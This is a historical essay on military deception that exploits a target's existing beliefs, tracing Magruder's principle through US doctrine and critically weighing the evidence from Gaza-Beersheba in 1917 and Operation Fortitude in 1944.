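# Deception that exploits and reinforces the target's existing beliefs

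## What does it mean to deceive someone through what they already believe?

*Military Deception* (2012), a Joint Chiefs of Staff manual for all the US armed services, defines military deception as deliberately misleading an opponent's decision-makers so that they do something, or fail to do something, to the deceiver's advantage. The aim is to influence action, so the deceiver gains nothing if a general believes a false story but would have placed his troops the same way without it. The target is the person whose decision the deceiver wants to influence. Spies, radar operators and newspapers are channels through which a story reaches the target. Deceivers use them to pass planted evidence, which is true or false information placed where the target will find it and be misled. A double agent, a spy whom one side believes it employs but the other side controls, is one such channel.

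A preconception is a belief that the target held before the deceiver did anything. A deceiver can argue against it or reinforce it. US military doctrine holds that reinforcing it is generally easier, a claim known as Magruder's principle.

### The attacker's choice

Terrain, weather, supplies and the balance of forces often give an attacking general an obvious best place or time to attack, but the defender can work this out too and prepare. In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, Heuer (1981) pointed out that this leaves the attacker with two ways to achieve surprise. He can attack at the obvious point and use deception to make the defender expect him elsewhere, or he can reinforce the defender's original expectation and attack somewhere else.

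Heuer, a CIA veteran then writing for the Naval Postgraduate School in California, judged it far easier to strengthen a target's expectation than to change it, and wrote that deceptions of this kind "seldom fail". He reasoned that people tend to see what they expect and to fit new reports into the picture they already have. This is part of what psychologists call confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, weigh or read evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. A deceiver who works with the target's expectation therefore has a wide margin for error. The target may miss half the clues, or give weight to things the deceiver never thought of, and still reach the wanted conclusion. If the real plan leaks, the target will probably explain it away.

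A deceiver who works against the target's expectation has no such margin for error. The target must notice the clues and read them as the planners intended, and planners who have discussed a story at length overestimate how clear it will be to a stranger. For deceivers who have to work against expectation, Heuer advised starting with strong, obvious evidence, so that the target has to take the new idea seriously, and quickly following it with more. He thought it a mistake to save the best evidence for last, because by then the target may have ignored or forgotten the earlier hints.

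Heuer's most extreme example comes from the Second World War, when the British controlled several German spies as double agents and tried to discredit one of them so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans refused to believe that the man had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved. The story supports one half of the claim, that beliefs are hard to shift, but it is a single case. Heuer drew most of his evidence from laboratory psychology and acknowledged the problems of applying such findings to the real world.

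Reinforcing what the defender already believes is easier, but it also has disadvantages. If the defender expects an attack at a certain place because it is the best place, an attacker who goes elsewhere accepts worse ground, longer supply lines or too little water. The attacker also has to know what the defender expects. According to Wirtz in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, deception succeeds only if the deceiver understands the history, culture and bureaucratic habits that determine which false pictures the target will find plausible.

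### Where the name comes from

The principle got its name in "Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore", a research paper that the CIA's Office of Research and Development prepared in 1980. It holds that inducing an opponent to keep an existing belief is generally easier than changing the belief with invented evidence, which the trade calls "notional". A deceiver should therefore look for a way to exploit what the opponent thinks before trying to change it.

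The paper links the principle to the Confederate general John Bankhead Magruder and his part in the American Civil War battle of Gaines's Mill, near Richmond, on 27 June 1862. It takes the story from the Civil War historian Bruce Catton and from Ronald Lewin, who wrote about codebreaking in the Second World War. Robert E. Lee had taken most of the Confederate army north of the Chickahominy River to attack one wing of George McClellan's Union army. Magruder stayed south of the river with the troops left in front of Richmond, and his show of strength held a much larger Union force in place. McClellan already believed that the Confederates outnumbered him, so his order of battle (the estimate of an opponent's units, their strength and their locations) was wrong before Magruder did anything.

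The attribution is uncertain. According to a footnote in the paper, other accounts credit Lee or Stonewall Jackson. It is also unclear how much persuading McClellan needed. According to Emerging Civil War's *Southerners Have Fun with McClellan's "Change of Base"* (2022), he warned the Secretary of War at about one o'clock that afternoon, well before Lee's first assault, that he might have to pull back towards the James River. The same article cites the historian Ethan Rafuse, who says McClellan was considering a move to the James as early as 3 May. A commander already considering such a move is the kind of target the principle recommends, but McClellan might have pulled back even if the line facing him had been silent.

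Magruder's reputation for trickery rests largely on an earlier episode. The National Park Service's *John B. Magruder* credits him with delaying the Union advance in the Peninsula Campaign of 1862 through "elaborate ruses" that made his army look much larger than it was. Emerging Civil War's *On The March* (2022) is about the best-known of these, at Yorktown in April, which involved a lot of marching and noise. One reader commented there that Magruder did not deceive McClellan at all, and that the evidence consists of two officers describing the redeployment of one regiment. Another pointed out that Union maps showed the Warwick River running along the peninsula when it actually ran across McClellan's path. Blog comments are weak evidence, but a map error like that would have slowed McClellan even without a ruse.

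### Two earlier forms of the idea

British planners in Palestine had used the same approach in 1917. Their army had attacked the Turkish line head-on at Gaza in March and April and failed both times. For the third attempt, on 31 October, they planned to break the line at Beersheba, its inland end, while the Turks kept watching Gaza. According to the Military Intelligence Museum, Turkish soldiers picked up a bloodstained haversack on 10 October that a fleeing British officer had dropped. The papers inside named Gaza as the main target, gave a date in November and described Beersheba as a diversion. The British had added personal letters and £20, then a substantial sum, to make the loss look accidental.

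Major Richard Meinertzhagen later claimed that he had devised the ruse and carried it out. Childs (2023), in *Beersheba and the Art of Deception*, rejects this, saying that James Belgrave suggested the haversack and Captain Arthur Neate was probably the rider. Much of the case against Meinertzhagen comes from Brian Garfield's book *The Meinertzhagen Mystery*. According to Roads to the Great War (2019), Garfield argues that the ruse took place but that almost everything Meinertzhagen claimed for himself was false. In *J D Belgrave DSO RA*, a thread on a First World War forum, michaeldr (2018) says that Garfield's evidence includes a seven-page secret memo in which Belgrave proposed the idea to the British commander, Edmund Allenby.

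Childs also doubts that the haversack had much effect, and the Ottoman evidence is mixed. The Australian War Memorial's *The view from the other side* describes an Ottoman officer, Hüsnü, who attached great importance to the captured British plans. But it also reproduces a report of 18 November 1917 to the headquarters of the Yildirim Army Group, which commanded the Turkish forces on that front. The report gives reasons for the lack of reserves at Beersheba, including a possible landing on the coast and a shortage of water. The British had faked the preparations for a landing, which Childs says included a sham camp on Cyprus, buoys laid for transports and enquiries about supplies for a large force. The water shortage was real, and was the sort of handicap that made Beersheba an unlikely place to attack.

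Dudley Clarke, who ran British deception in the Middle East in the Second World War, made it a working rule that a cover plan, the false story that hides a real operation, should rest on what the enemy believes and hopes for. Wavell Room (2022), a British defence website, sets a similar condition: a successful deception needs an audience that "wants to believe something which is false". Magruder's principle is broader because it also covers beliefs the target does not want to be true, presumably including McClellan's belief that he was outnumbered.

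### False certainty and ambiguity

Deceivers can try to make a target certain of one falsehood or leave it unsure among many possibilities. *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, part of a U.S. Army manual on battlefield deception from the late 1980s, calls the first M-deception (for misdirection) and the second A-deception (for ambiguity). The manual illustrates the difference with a game in which an attacker can strike at one of two places and the defender has troops for only one. If the defender guesses, the attacker finds his chosen place undefended half the time. The attacker can create ambiguity by persuading the defender that a third place is also under threat, which raises the attacker's chance to two in three. With n equally plausible places, the chance is (n − 1)/n, which approaches certainty as n grows. Misdirection needs only the original two places, because the attacker convinces the defender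 to guard one and then strikes the other.

In practice, a deceiver can make only a limited number of false threats. The planners of the deception covering the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943 dropped their sham threats to northern and western France and to the islands of Pantelleria and Lampedusa. The Germans would have found so many threats hard to believe, and Sicily would have stood out as almost the only place not under threat.

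Magruder's principle applies mainly to deception that makes the target certain of something false. The deceiver needs the target to believe one particular falsehood, and a preconception supplies one that the target already accepts. A firm belief is an obstacle when the deceiver wants to create ambiguity, because he then needs the target to doubt. Preconceptions still matter in that case, since the target has to find each extra possibility plausible, but the deceiver does not depend on any single preconception.

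The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) defines "ambiguity-decreasing" deception as displaying evidence that convinces a decision-maker that his existing beliefs are true. The manual recommends it against strong-minded commanders who accept risk, and recommends creating ambiguity against indecisive ones. The case that gave Magruder's principle its name fits the second category better. McClellan was famously cautious, and the manual lists creating an illusion of strength where there is weakness, as Magruder did, under ambiguity. The categories are not strict, and the older Army manual had noted that most real deceptions combine the two.

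### Deceiving with the truth

A deceiver can achieve either aim, in the words of the older manual, "by telling only the truth". One of its examples is the British raid on the German weapons site at Peenemünde on 17 August 1943. The British had routinely sent Mosquito bombers to Berlin along the same route. That night eight Mosquitoes flew it again, and the Germans took them for the vanguard of another attack on the capital. The eight aircraft drew 203 German fighters to Berlin while 597 bombers set out for Peenemünde. The British lost 40 of those bombers. The Germans saw real aircraft flying to Berlin and drew the false conclusion themselves, from a pattern the British had taught them.

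The U.S. Army's 2019 manual advises planners to use as little falsehood as the story needs and surround it with true material the target can check, because contrary evidence can expose any false item. The haversack at Gaza held cipher information that would help the Turks read British wireless messages, but the messages were false.

### The principle in US doctrine

FM 90-2 uses wording close to the CIA paper's, stating that it is generally easier to leave an enemy with a belief he already holds than to use "notional evidence to change that belief". Its evidence is a count of historical cases and the Normandy landings of 1944, where the Allied cover plan, Operation Fortitude, reinforced the German belief that the invasion would come at the Pas de Calais.

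By 2012 the wording had changed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff compared maintaining a belief with deceiving the target "for the purpose of changing that belief", and the Army used the same wording in 2019. This widens the claim slightly, because a deception meant to change a belief may use only true items and no notional evidence. Neither version compares reinforcing a belief with honest persuasion, so the principle gives no reason to think that people cannot change their minds when the evidence against their beliefs is good. The Joint Chiefs' example is the German offensive in the Ardennes in December 1944. Its code name, "Watch on the Rhine", suggested a defensive operation, which American forces expected.

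Monroe (2012), in *Deception*, reviewed decades of Army manuals and found that their treatment of deception ranged from emphasis to neglect. When the Army released its 2019 deception manual, Marcec (2019), in *Combined Arms Center releases new Army-specific military deception doctrine*, wrote that the Army had consistently relied on joint publications for the topic. That claim overlooks the Army's own FM 90-2.

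Most of this repetition comes from connected sources, not from several institutions reaching the same conclusion separately. The 2019 manual credits its maxims to the CIA paper, and FM 90-2 cites the paper too. The CIA office behind the paper also funded *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a Naval Postgraduate School report with Heuer among its authors. His 1981 article therefore came out of the same small circle and doesn't independently confirm the conclusion.

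### When there is no deceiver

People can keep a false belief without anyone's help. Heuer thought that vivid memories of the Second World War, which nobody had planted, had biased Soviet estimates of whether Germany might again become a military threat. Both Army manuals describe a German aircraft that made a forced landing near Malines in Belgium early in that war, carrying attack plans for Holland and Belgium. The officers on board tried to burn the papers and failed. According to the manuals, the Belgian authorities thought the Germans could not be so careless with real plans and decided that the papers were part of a deception. The plans were real, and the Belgians had misled themselves because they were wary of being deceived.

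Self-deception of this kind requires only a false belief and evidence that the believer misreads. Deception also requires someone who chose the evidence to bring about a particular decision. The difference matters for counterdeception, the effort to detect deception aimed at oneself and limit its effect. An analyst can look for a spy under hostile control or a source with a motive to mislead. If the error is the analyst's own, he will find neither, and the search may leave him more confident than before.

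A deception that follows Magruder's principle is hard to distinguish from the target's own mistake, because the target already held the belief in either case. When he acts on it, he may be responding to planted evidence, to his own mistake or to some of each, and the deceiver can't tell which. To credit the deception, a historian has to show that the planted evidence reached the target and that without it he would have wavered, moved sooner or put his reserves somewhere else. McClellan was already writing about a withdrawal before Lee's first assault at Gaines's Mill, and the scarcity of wells at Beersheba gave the Ottoman command a reason to doubt a major attack there, apart from the planted haversack.

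## How did Operation Fortitude use German expectations, and how much did it achieve?

Operation Fortitude was the main deception covering the Allied invasion of France. Fortitude South threatened the Pas de Calais, the part of the French coast nearest to England, and Fortitude North threatened Norway. The Allies landed in Normandy, about 150 miles south-west of Calais, on 6 June 1944. Their planners wanted the Germans to keep troops away from Normandy before the landings and, more importantly, for as long as possible afterwards.

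American doctrine cites Operation Fortitude in support of Magruder's principle, on the assumption that German commanders expected an attack at Calais. Most of them did, but Hitler had doubts, and historians still disagree about how much the deception added.

### What German commanders believed in spring 1944

The Germans had good reason to expect a landing at Calais. It offered the shortest crossing, and so the quickest turnaround for ships and aircraft. Ricklefs, in *Fortitude South*, adds that the area had three large harbours, good beaches and the most direct route into Germany, and that Hitler had planned to cross there for his own invasion of Britain. Normandy's main advantage was that the Germans would defend it less heavily. The economist Vincent Crawford later modelled this trade-off as a game.

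Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, who commanded the German forces in the west, had a further reason to expect a landing at the Pas de Calais, because Germany was building launching sites there for its V-weapons, the flying bombs and rockets aimed at England. He said that if he were Bernard Montgomery, the British general commanding the landing, he would attack there. The remark comes from an article by Craig Bickell on Fortitude South, but the source used here is a weak one, a summary of the article that Tidewater posted on a sports forum as *Operation FORTITUDE (D-Day Deception)*.

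German intelligence had little evidence to test the guess against. ibiblio's *German Defense Measures, 1944*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, explains that Allied aircraft severely restricted German reconnaissance, that the British closed their coastal areas in April, and that reports from neutral countries were plentiful but confusing. Officers therefore relied more on inference than on fact, and they weighed even accurate reports against what they already thought. The chapter dates from 1951, about twenty years before the British disclosed their use of double agents, and it treats the last German agents in England as genuine.

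The German command was acting on its expectations about where the Allies would land before the Allied chiefs approved Fortitude on 18 February 1944. At the end of 1943, Hitler ordered all available forces to assemble behind the Fifteenth Army, which held the coast from Belgium to the Rouen area, and behind the neighbouring part of the Seventh Army, which held Normandy and Brittany. He thought the Seventh Army's sector was much less threatened than the Fifteenth's. Three of the four divisions that other sectors gave up went to the Fifteenth Army. By 30 April the Germans had put 93 of the 132 coastal guns between the Pas de Calais and the Seine under concrete (70%), compared with 27 of 47 in Normandy (57%).

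In March, while his generals almost all expected a landing at the Pas de Calais, Hitler decided that the Allies would probably land in Brittany or on the Cotentin, the peninsula in western Normandy with the port of Cherbourg at its tip. He thought a bridgehead there would be easy to defend. According to ibiblio, the records do not show how he reached this view. After the war, German generals rarely credited Hitler with military judgement, but they agreed that he was the first to point to Normandy. *Behind Enemy Plans* (Podliska, Hecox and Sagun, 2021) dates his belief in a Normandy landing to the beginning of April.

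Admiral Theodor Krancke, who commanded the German navy in the west, came close to predicting the landing site from the evidence. On 26 April he noted that recent air photographs showed no activity in the ports of south-east England or the mouth of the Thames, where ships for a Calais landing should have been gathering. Allied aircraft were concentrating on coastal guns and radar stations between Boulogne and Cherbourg, and Allied ships were sweeping and laying mines off the same coast. Krancke concluded that the landing would come there, perhaps on the Cotentin. In May he saw that Allied bombers had spared only two major French ports, Cherbourg and Le Havre, which suggested that the Allies wanted to use them.

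Yet he still believed that the large landings would be in the Pas de Calais. On 4 June he reported that an attack was not imminent and that the preparations might be part of a huge hoax.

These doubts led the Germans to strengthen Normandy before the landing, and Fortitude South did not stop them. In April the 21st Panzer (armoured) Division moved from Rennes in Brittany to Caen, just inland from what became the British beaches. In early May, at Hitler's insistence, the Seventh Army diverted the 91st Division, a parachute regiment and several smaller units to the Cotentin. They were in place about three weeks before two American airborne divisions dropped there.

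Tidewater infers from these moves that Erwin Rommel, who commanded the army group on the Channel coast under Rundstedt, expected the invasion in Normandy. But according to the official history, which draws on the Seventh Army's war diary, Rommel and Rundstedt expected an airborne attack on the Cotentin but did not think it would be part of the main Allied effort. On 5 May the Seventh Army proposed moving a whole corps from Brittany if the Allies landed in Normandy in strength, and Rommel refused. He also kept his other two panzer divisions where they could support the Fifteenth Army.

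By the end of May, Hitler held a similar view. On 27 May he told Hiroshi Ōshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, that he expected diversionary attacks in several places, including Norway, Denmark and the French Mediterranean coast, followed by an attack in force across the Strait of Dover. A commander who believed this could correctly predict a landing in Normandy and still keep his reserves near Calais.

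The idea that the Allies would make several landings also came from the Germans themselves. On 22 January the Allies landed at Anzio in Italy, then paused for about a week instead of pushing inland. General Alfred Jodl, chief of operations at the German armed forces high command (OKW), believed Anzio was the first of several attacks around the edge of Europe, meant to scatter German reserves before the Allies crossed the Channel. OKW had planned to send eight divisions to France from Scandinavia, Italy and the Balkans as soon as the main attack came. It cancelled the plan in March, partly because it might not be able to tell which attack was the main one, and partly because conditions in Russia and the Mediterranean were changing almost daily.

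Jodl formed this theory about four weeks before the Allied chiefs approved Fortitude. British deception may still have contributed, because in January OKW had also relied on a report from agents in England about the number of Allied landing ships. According to *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001), the British controlled every German agent in the country by August 1940.

### The invented army group

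The first version of Fortitude South came from Noel Wild's deception staff at the headquarters of Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander. Wild assumed the Germans would notice the preparations in southern England, and he wanted them to think the troops would attack the Pas de Calais in July. After the real landing, six fictional divisions in England would maintain the threat to Calais.

Colonel David Strangeways, who ran deception for Montgomery, saw several faults in this. The Germans might notice that the Allies were ready by early June. If they then believed the Calais attack was still weeks away, they would have time to defeat the Normandy landing and return to Calais. Wild's Calais force also included two real corps due to land in Normandy, where the Germans could identify them. Strangeways also doubted that the Germans would believe Montgomery could run two invasions at once.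 He had learned deception under Dudley Clarke in North Africa, and he judged a plan by what it would make the enemy do. On 23 February he tore up a copy of the plan in front of Wild's staff and said he would rewrite it.

Strangeways's version gave the Calais attack its own army and general. The Allies had set up a headquarters called the First United States Army Group for administrative purposes but never used it, and the Germans had learned of it from intercepted radio messages. Strangeways filled it with a mixture of real and fictional formations, placed it in south-east England and made it look like the bulk of the Allied forces in the country. Its new commander was George Patton, an American general the Germans rated highly and knew to be a rival of Montgomery. In the new story, the Normandy landing was a diversion, and Patton would attack the Pas de Calais some weeks later, once the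 Germans had moved their reserves.

Under Wild's plan, the German belief that the Allies would invade at Calais would have become much less useful on the day they landed in Normandy. Strangeways made the belief more useful after the landing, because any German division waiting for Patton at Calais could not fight in Normandy.

### How the story reached Berlin

Strangeways divided the work into six parts: leaks through double agents, radio traffic, dummy landing craft, bombing around Calais, signs of activity at Dover, and lights at night where the dummy craft lay. The radio operators imitated an army gathering in Kent. According to Ricklefs, many of them did not know how to produce traffic like the Germans were used to hearing, so they recorded real exercises on magnetic wire and wrote scripts from the recordings.

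Ricklefs also credits dummy tanks, oil depots and airfields with "amazing success", but this is doubtful. He says that German pilots discovered and avoided nearly all the fake airfields. Strangeways refused to carry out most of the physical deception because he thought German aircraft could no longer get over England to see it. Krancke's photographs suggest that some did get through, and in late April the photographs showed no invasion fleet in the south-east.

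A better visual trick used real troops. The Allies were sending home a sick German general captured in North Africa. On the way to London, his escort drove him through the actual invasion forces but told him he was in Kent. He could report, believing it, that he had seen a large army opposite Calais.

Double agents carried out most of the deception. MI5, the British security service, ran them, and the Twenty Committee decided what they could tell the Germans. The system was called "Double Cross" because the Roman numeral for twenty is XX. It had grown out of German carelessness. Tavares reports that of the 21 agents Germany sent ahead of its planned invasion of Britain, 20 surrendered or were captured and one killed himself. The Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, had told each new agent to contact one already in the country, and the ones already there worked for MI5.

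The most important agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He had offered to spy for the Germans in Madrid, intending to work for the British. He told the Germans he had gone to England, but he was in Lisbon, where he wrote 39 reports in nine months using a map, a tourist guide and a dictionary of military terms. One report described an invented convoy sailing from Liverpool to Malta, and British codebreakers found that German submarines were preparing to attack it. The British, who had turned Pujol away several times, then brought him to London.

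By 1944 Garbo claimed to have 27 agents reporting to him, all imaginary. If a report turned out to be false, he could blame the agent and keep his own reputation. The Abwehr's trust was hard to lose anyway, as the British had found when they tried and failed to discredit another of their double agents.

Garbo and his colleagues reported small details, such as the badges on soldiers' sleeves and the markings on vehicles, and German analysts assembled the picture themselves. A single spy who handed over the whole invasion plan would have aroused suspicion. Reports from the central south coast were mostly accurate. Those from the south-west mentioned few troops, although many were there, and those from the south-east described units that were largely imaginary. The analysts therefore had many true items to check, but the reports misled them about where most of the army was.

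The British could check how well this was working because they were reading German ciphers, which gave them a better view of their target's beliefs than most deceivers have had. Tavares describes a "closed loop" in which the deceivers sent a story through an agent, watched for it in German messages, and changed whatever the Germans did not believe. They also had Ōshima's account of his conversation with Hitler, from a message the Allies had decrypted by 1 June.

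The decrypts could show that German officers had received a report, and sometimes that they believed its conclusion, but rarely whether the report had caused the belief. The British learned from Ōshima's message that Hitler expected the main attack at Dover, but he had strengthened that coast before the deception began.

### How many divisions did the Allies have?

Foreign Armies West, the German army's intelligence branch for the western front, estimated total Allied strength at 75 to 90 divisions in April and May 1944, according to Podliska and colleagues. Montgomery had 37 divisions for the invasion. The comparison is rough because his figure covered only his own forces, but the Germans still credited the Allies with far more troops than they could land.

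Other German estimates were high too. On 28 January, OKW told Hitler that the Allies had enough landing ships to carry 25 divisions in each wave. On 8 May, Rundstedt estimated that the ships the Germans had observed could carry 12 or 13 divisions, but he expected at least 20 in the first wave because he allowed for ports they had not observed. The Germans also misjudged where the troops were. Weapons and Warfare, an anonymous history blog, describes a German intelligence map of 15 May, later captured in Italy, that placed most of the Allied troops in the east of Britain.

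Fortitude was not the only cause of the inflated German estimates of Allied strength. Podliska and colleagues blame both double agents and rivalry between German offices. In Tidewater's account of the rivalry, Hitler kept taking divisions from France to fight in Russia, and the intelligence service of the SS, the Nazi party's armed organisation, justified this by cutting the estimates. The army's intelligence officers learned to expect the cut and doubled their figures in advance. If this account is right, these officers already wanted extra divisions to report when the British supplied imaginary ones.

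The false order of battle makes Fortitude more than a simple case of Magruder's principle. German commanders had long expected an attack at Calais, but they did not already believe that a second invasion army was waiting in Kent. The British had to create that belief with false evidence, which is the harder task according to the principle. Weapons and Warfare reports that the agents had been building up the imaginary units for fifteen months.

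They needed to do so because the landing itself would be powerful evidence against an attack at Calais. A German general who saw the Allies ashore in Normandy could still expect an attack at Calais only if he thought Normandy was a diversion, and that made sense only if the Allies had many more troops. If the Germans had known the true figure of 37 divisions, they would have seen the threat to Calais shrink each time another division crossed to Normandy. By their own estimate, 38 to 53 divisions would still be in England after all 37 had gone.

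The new belief was easier to plant than most because it fitted Jodl's theory of several landings, it suited an intelligence branch that already had reasons to give high estimates of Allied strength, and the Germans had very little independent evidence against it. It also made Hitler's correct guess about Normandy less useful to him. Podliska and colleagues say the inflated estimates led him to expect a diversionary attack before the main one.

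### What the Germans did after 6 June

The landing achieved surprise. According to HistoryNet, General Walter Warlimont, Jodl's deputy, admitted afterwards that on the eve of the invasion the high command had no idea it was about to happen. On 5 June, Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, dismissed reports of an imminent invasion as a feint. He did not send the code words to bring his fighters from Germany to France until 7 June.

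Garbo warned his German controllers that the invasion was coming. The BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* explains that the British timed the warning to arrive too late to be useful, so that he would look well informed without endangering the landing. A few days later he reported, citing his imaginary agents, that the Normandy landing was a diversion and the main attack would come near Calais.

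The Abwehr's station in Madrid forwarded this report to Berlin, and British listeners intercepted it. An annotated copy of the decrypt on News Sniffer, a site that keeps copies of news articles, shows that the station transmitted it twice, on 8 and 9 June. One of the addressees was "Herold", probably a code name for Jodl. The intercept shows that the station trusted Garbo and that his report was on its way to senior officers. Google Arts & Culture goes too far in saying that it let the Allies know the German high command had accepted the deception. What the Germans did with their divisions is better evidence of what they believed.

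| Date in 1944 | German decision or movement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Hitler releases the 1st SS Panzer Division for Normandy | Tidewater |
| 10 June | Hitler cancels the release | Tidewater |
| 17 June | The division finally gets its release | Tidewater |
| 25 June | The division arrives in Normandy | Tidewater |
| By early July | One division, the 89th, has reached France from another theatre, and it goes to the Channel coast | ibiblio |
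| 18 July | The 116th Panzer Division gets its release from the Calais area | Tidewater |
| 28 July | The Fifteenth Army gets permission to move some of its troops to Normandy | Ricklefs |

The 1st SS Panzer Division is the most revealing case. Hitler decided to send it to Normandy, so he was briefly willing to weaken the defence of the Calais area, but he changed his mind within two days. In between, two double agents sent reports to Berlin: Garbo and Roman Czerniawski, a Polish officer whom the British called Brutus. On the night of 8 June, Brutus reported that Patton thought the diversion was going well and that the time had come to begin operations around Calais.

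The division took eight days to reach Normandy after its second release. Without the change of mind, it would have left on 8 June and, travelling at the same speed, arrived on about 16 June, nine days earlier than it did. Nine days was a long time for an armoured division to be absent from a battle that had begun on 6 June. This rough estimate relies on a second-hand summary of Bickell's dates and assumes that the roads and railways were in the same condition in both weeks.

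It is also unclear which message changed Hitler's mind, or whether either did. Rundstedt already believed that Calais was in danger, without any spy's report. The timing supports the view that the agents influenced the decision, and there is some evidence that senior commanders took such reports seriously. Ricklefs says that Rundstedt cited Garbo when reporting on meetings with Wilhelm Keitel, the head of OKW.

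A German commander could fear a second landing without thinking that Normandy was a feint. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Rommel expected further landings to relieve the pressure on the Allied troops in Normandy, so work on the defences continued elsewhere along the coast. He later thought the Allies had made a strategic error by not attempting another landing. A commander who reasoned like this would have kept some troops at Calais even if he had correctly identified Normandy as the main attack.

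The Allies kept up the threat of a second landing through the summer. When Patton arrived in Normandy with a real army, they spread a story that he had quarrelled over his troops and that Eisenhower had demoted him. Another general took over the imaginary army group. Tidewater quotes Bickell's judgement that the Germans regarded Normandy as a "subsidiary, although major, landing" until the end of June and by August had dismissed the possibility of a second one. The Allies formally ended the deception on 28 September.

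### Did Fortitude keep the Fifteenth Army at Calais?

In the usual account, Fortitude persuaded Hitler to leave the Fifteenth Army idle at Calais while the Allies established themselves in Normandy. The historian Mary Kathryn Barbier argues in *D-Day Deception* that other factors contributed at least as much to the victory, that writers persistently exaggerate Fortitude's effect on the fighting, and that the Allies could have succeeded without it.

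HistoryNet summarises her two main reasons. First, Allied bombing had damaged the French transport network so badly that the Fifteenth Army probably could not have reached Normandy in time, however much OKW wanted to move it. Second, the Germans had expected an attack at Calais from the start, so Garbo could at most strengthen that preconception.

German and British records support her point about transport. After an inspection tour in May, Rommel believed he would be unable to move units from the Calais side of his front into the invasion area. Even a "mobile" German infantry unit usually relied on bicycles and horse-drawn guns, and many coastal divisions were less mobile than that. According to a British official despatch in The Gazette, Allied planners had expected the Germans to concentrate up to twenty divisions in Normandy, eight of them armoured, within six days of the landing. Air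 attacks and French sabotage reduced German mobility far more than the planners had hoped.

Fortitude's admirers could reply that damaged railways delay a division only after someone has ordered it to move. Hitler cancelled the 1st SS Panzer Division's first order to move, and the division waited a week for another. The 116th Panzer Division waited until 18 July. The Fifteenth Army got permission for its partial move ten days later, when Allied aircraft still controlled the sky over France. If transport had been the only obstacle, Hitler would have had no reason to withhold the orders. So some of the delay came from a decision to hold the divisions back, based on the belief that the Allies might still attack Calais.

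It is harder to say where that belief came from. Bickell, again as Tidewater reports, finds that Fortitude South had some success and some significant failures before the landing, when Rommel moved strong units towards Normandy in spite of it, and that it did rather better afterwards. This fits the other evidence. The Germans had their own reasons to watch Calais before 6 June, and the false reports could only add to them. Those reasons alone were less convincing after the landing, but the imaginary army group gave the Germans a new one.

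Some historians rate the operation much more highly. Michael Howard, who wrote the official history of British strategic deception, called Fortitude "perhaps the most complex and successful deception operation" in the history of war. Liberation Trilogy's *A BODYGUARD OF LIES* repeats this judgement. Howard knew the British records well, and his opinion carries weight. But an operation can be complex and persuade its target completely without changing the outcome of a battle. Barbier could accept that the Germans believed the story and still deny that it much affected what the Fifteenth Army could do.

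Some German failures had nothing to do with deception or transport. Podliska and colleagues argue that the Germans had a workable plan for defeating an invasion, but that Krancke and the air force commander in France, Hugo Sperrle, failed to carry it out on the day. The loss of OKW's eight reinforcing divisions also had other causes. By March, heavy Soviet attacks were forcing Germany to send troops east from France, including the II SS Panzer Corps with two armoured divisions. The official history considers German confusion about Allied intentions a relatively small problem by comparison.

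The evidence therefore best supports a limited claim for Fortitude. The operation probably delayed the release of armoured divisions from the Calais area, in one case by more than a week, and it helped keep the fear of a second landing alive into July. The evidence does not show that the Fifteenth Army was willing and able to leave Calais and stayed only because of Garbo.

### Norway and the problem of proof

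Fortitude North had less of a real threat to build on. *Strategic Deception* (Donovan, 2002) describes how the Allies invented a British Fourth Army headquartered in Edinburgh Castle. Its supposed task was to land at Stavanger and Narvik in Norway, bring neutral Sweden into the war, and advance through Denmark towards Berlin. The Allies made General Andrew Thorne its nominal commander because German officers knew him from his time as a military attaché in Berlin, but Colonel R. M. MacLeod did most of the daily work.

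MacLeod sent officers and radio operators across Scotland to transmit the routine messages of an army. They began on 22 March 1944, and the whole network was on the air by 6 April. They mixed real formations with fictional ones until the army seemed to have more than 250,000 men. The Royal Navy simulated two assault fleets and later brought real ships into the Firth of Forth, where British fighters occasionally let German aircraft through to photograph them. The double agents Mutt and Jeff reported on troop movements and visiting generals. Diplomats made demands on Sweden. Newspapers and radio stations carried football results and wedding announcements for fictional soldiers.

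By late spring Hitler had thirteen army divisions in Norway, which the Allies took as success. Donovan calls the Fortitude operations "quite successful in fixing German forces", but he also gives a reason to doubt that the Fourth Army kept the divisions there. After the First World War, Admiral Wolfgang Wegener wrote an essay blaming Germany's defeat on British control of the North Sea, which had confined the German fleet. Hitler read it and became obsessed with holding Scandinavia, which was partly why he invaded Norway in 1940.

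The troop movements support the same conclusion. In the winter of 1943–44 the Germans took one infantry division from Norway for the Russian front and replaced it with another of roughly equal strength, so they were already maintaining the garrison before MacLeod's operators sent their first message. OKW's plan to move divisions from Norway and Denmark to France lapsed in March, which the official history attributes to the expectation of several landings and to the crises in Russia and the Mediterranean. After the invasion the Germans did send a division, the 89th, from Norway to France. This was a small failure for Fortitude North, but the division went to the Channel coast instead of Normandy, which may have been a small success for Fortitude South.

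The period before Fortitude doesn't offer a clean comparison either, because the British had used the same fictional Fourth Army to threaten Norway in 1943, in an operation called Tindall. If Hitler's garrison there was already large at the start of 1944, either Tindall or Wegener's influence could explain it.

Roger Hesketh, who worked on Fortitude at Eisenhower's headquarters and later wrote its history, found no evidence that false radio traffic or visual tricks had contributed anything in the north. His doubt is more persuasive because he had good reason to claim the radio deception as a success. The Germans may not have been listening to the frequencies MacLeod's operators used. The clearest sign that they were listening is that a German fighter fired on Edinburgh Castle three days after the transmissions began, but Donovan leaves open whether that was a coincidence.

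The Allies meant Fortitude North to keep German troops in Norway, so historians have no troop movement to examine. Hitler's own belief that the Allies would attack there explains why the troops stayed as well as the deception does. In the south, Hitler briefly released an armoured division and then called it back, so the agents may have changed at least one decision. The accounts of Fortitude North describe no similar moment. The British could learn from decrypted messages that Hitler feared an attack on Norway, but he had feared one for years, and the messages would have looked much the same if Mutt and Jeff had sent nothing.

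## Does the historical record show that confirming beliefs works better than changing them?

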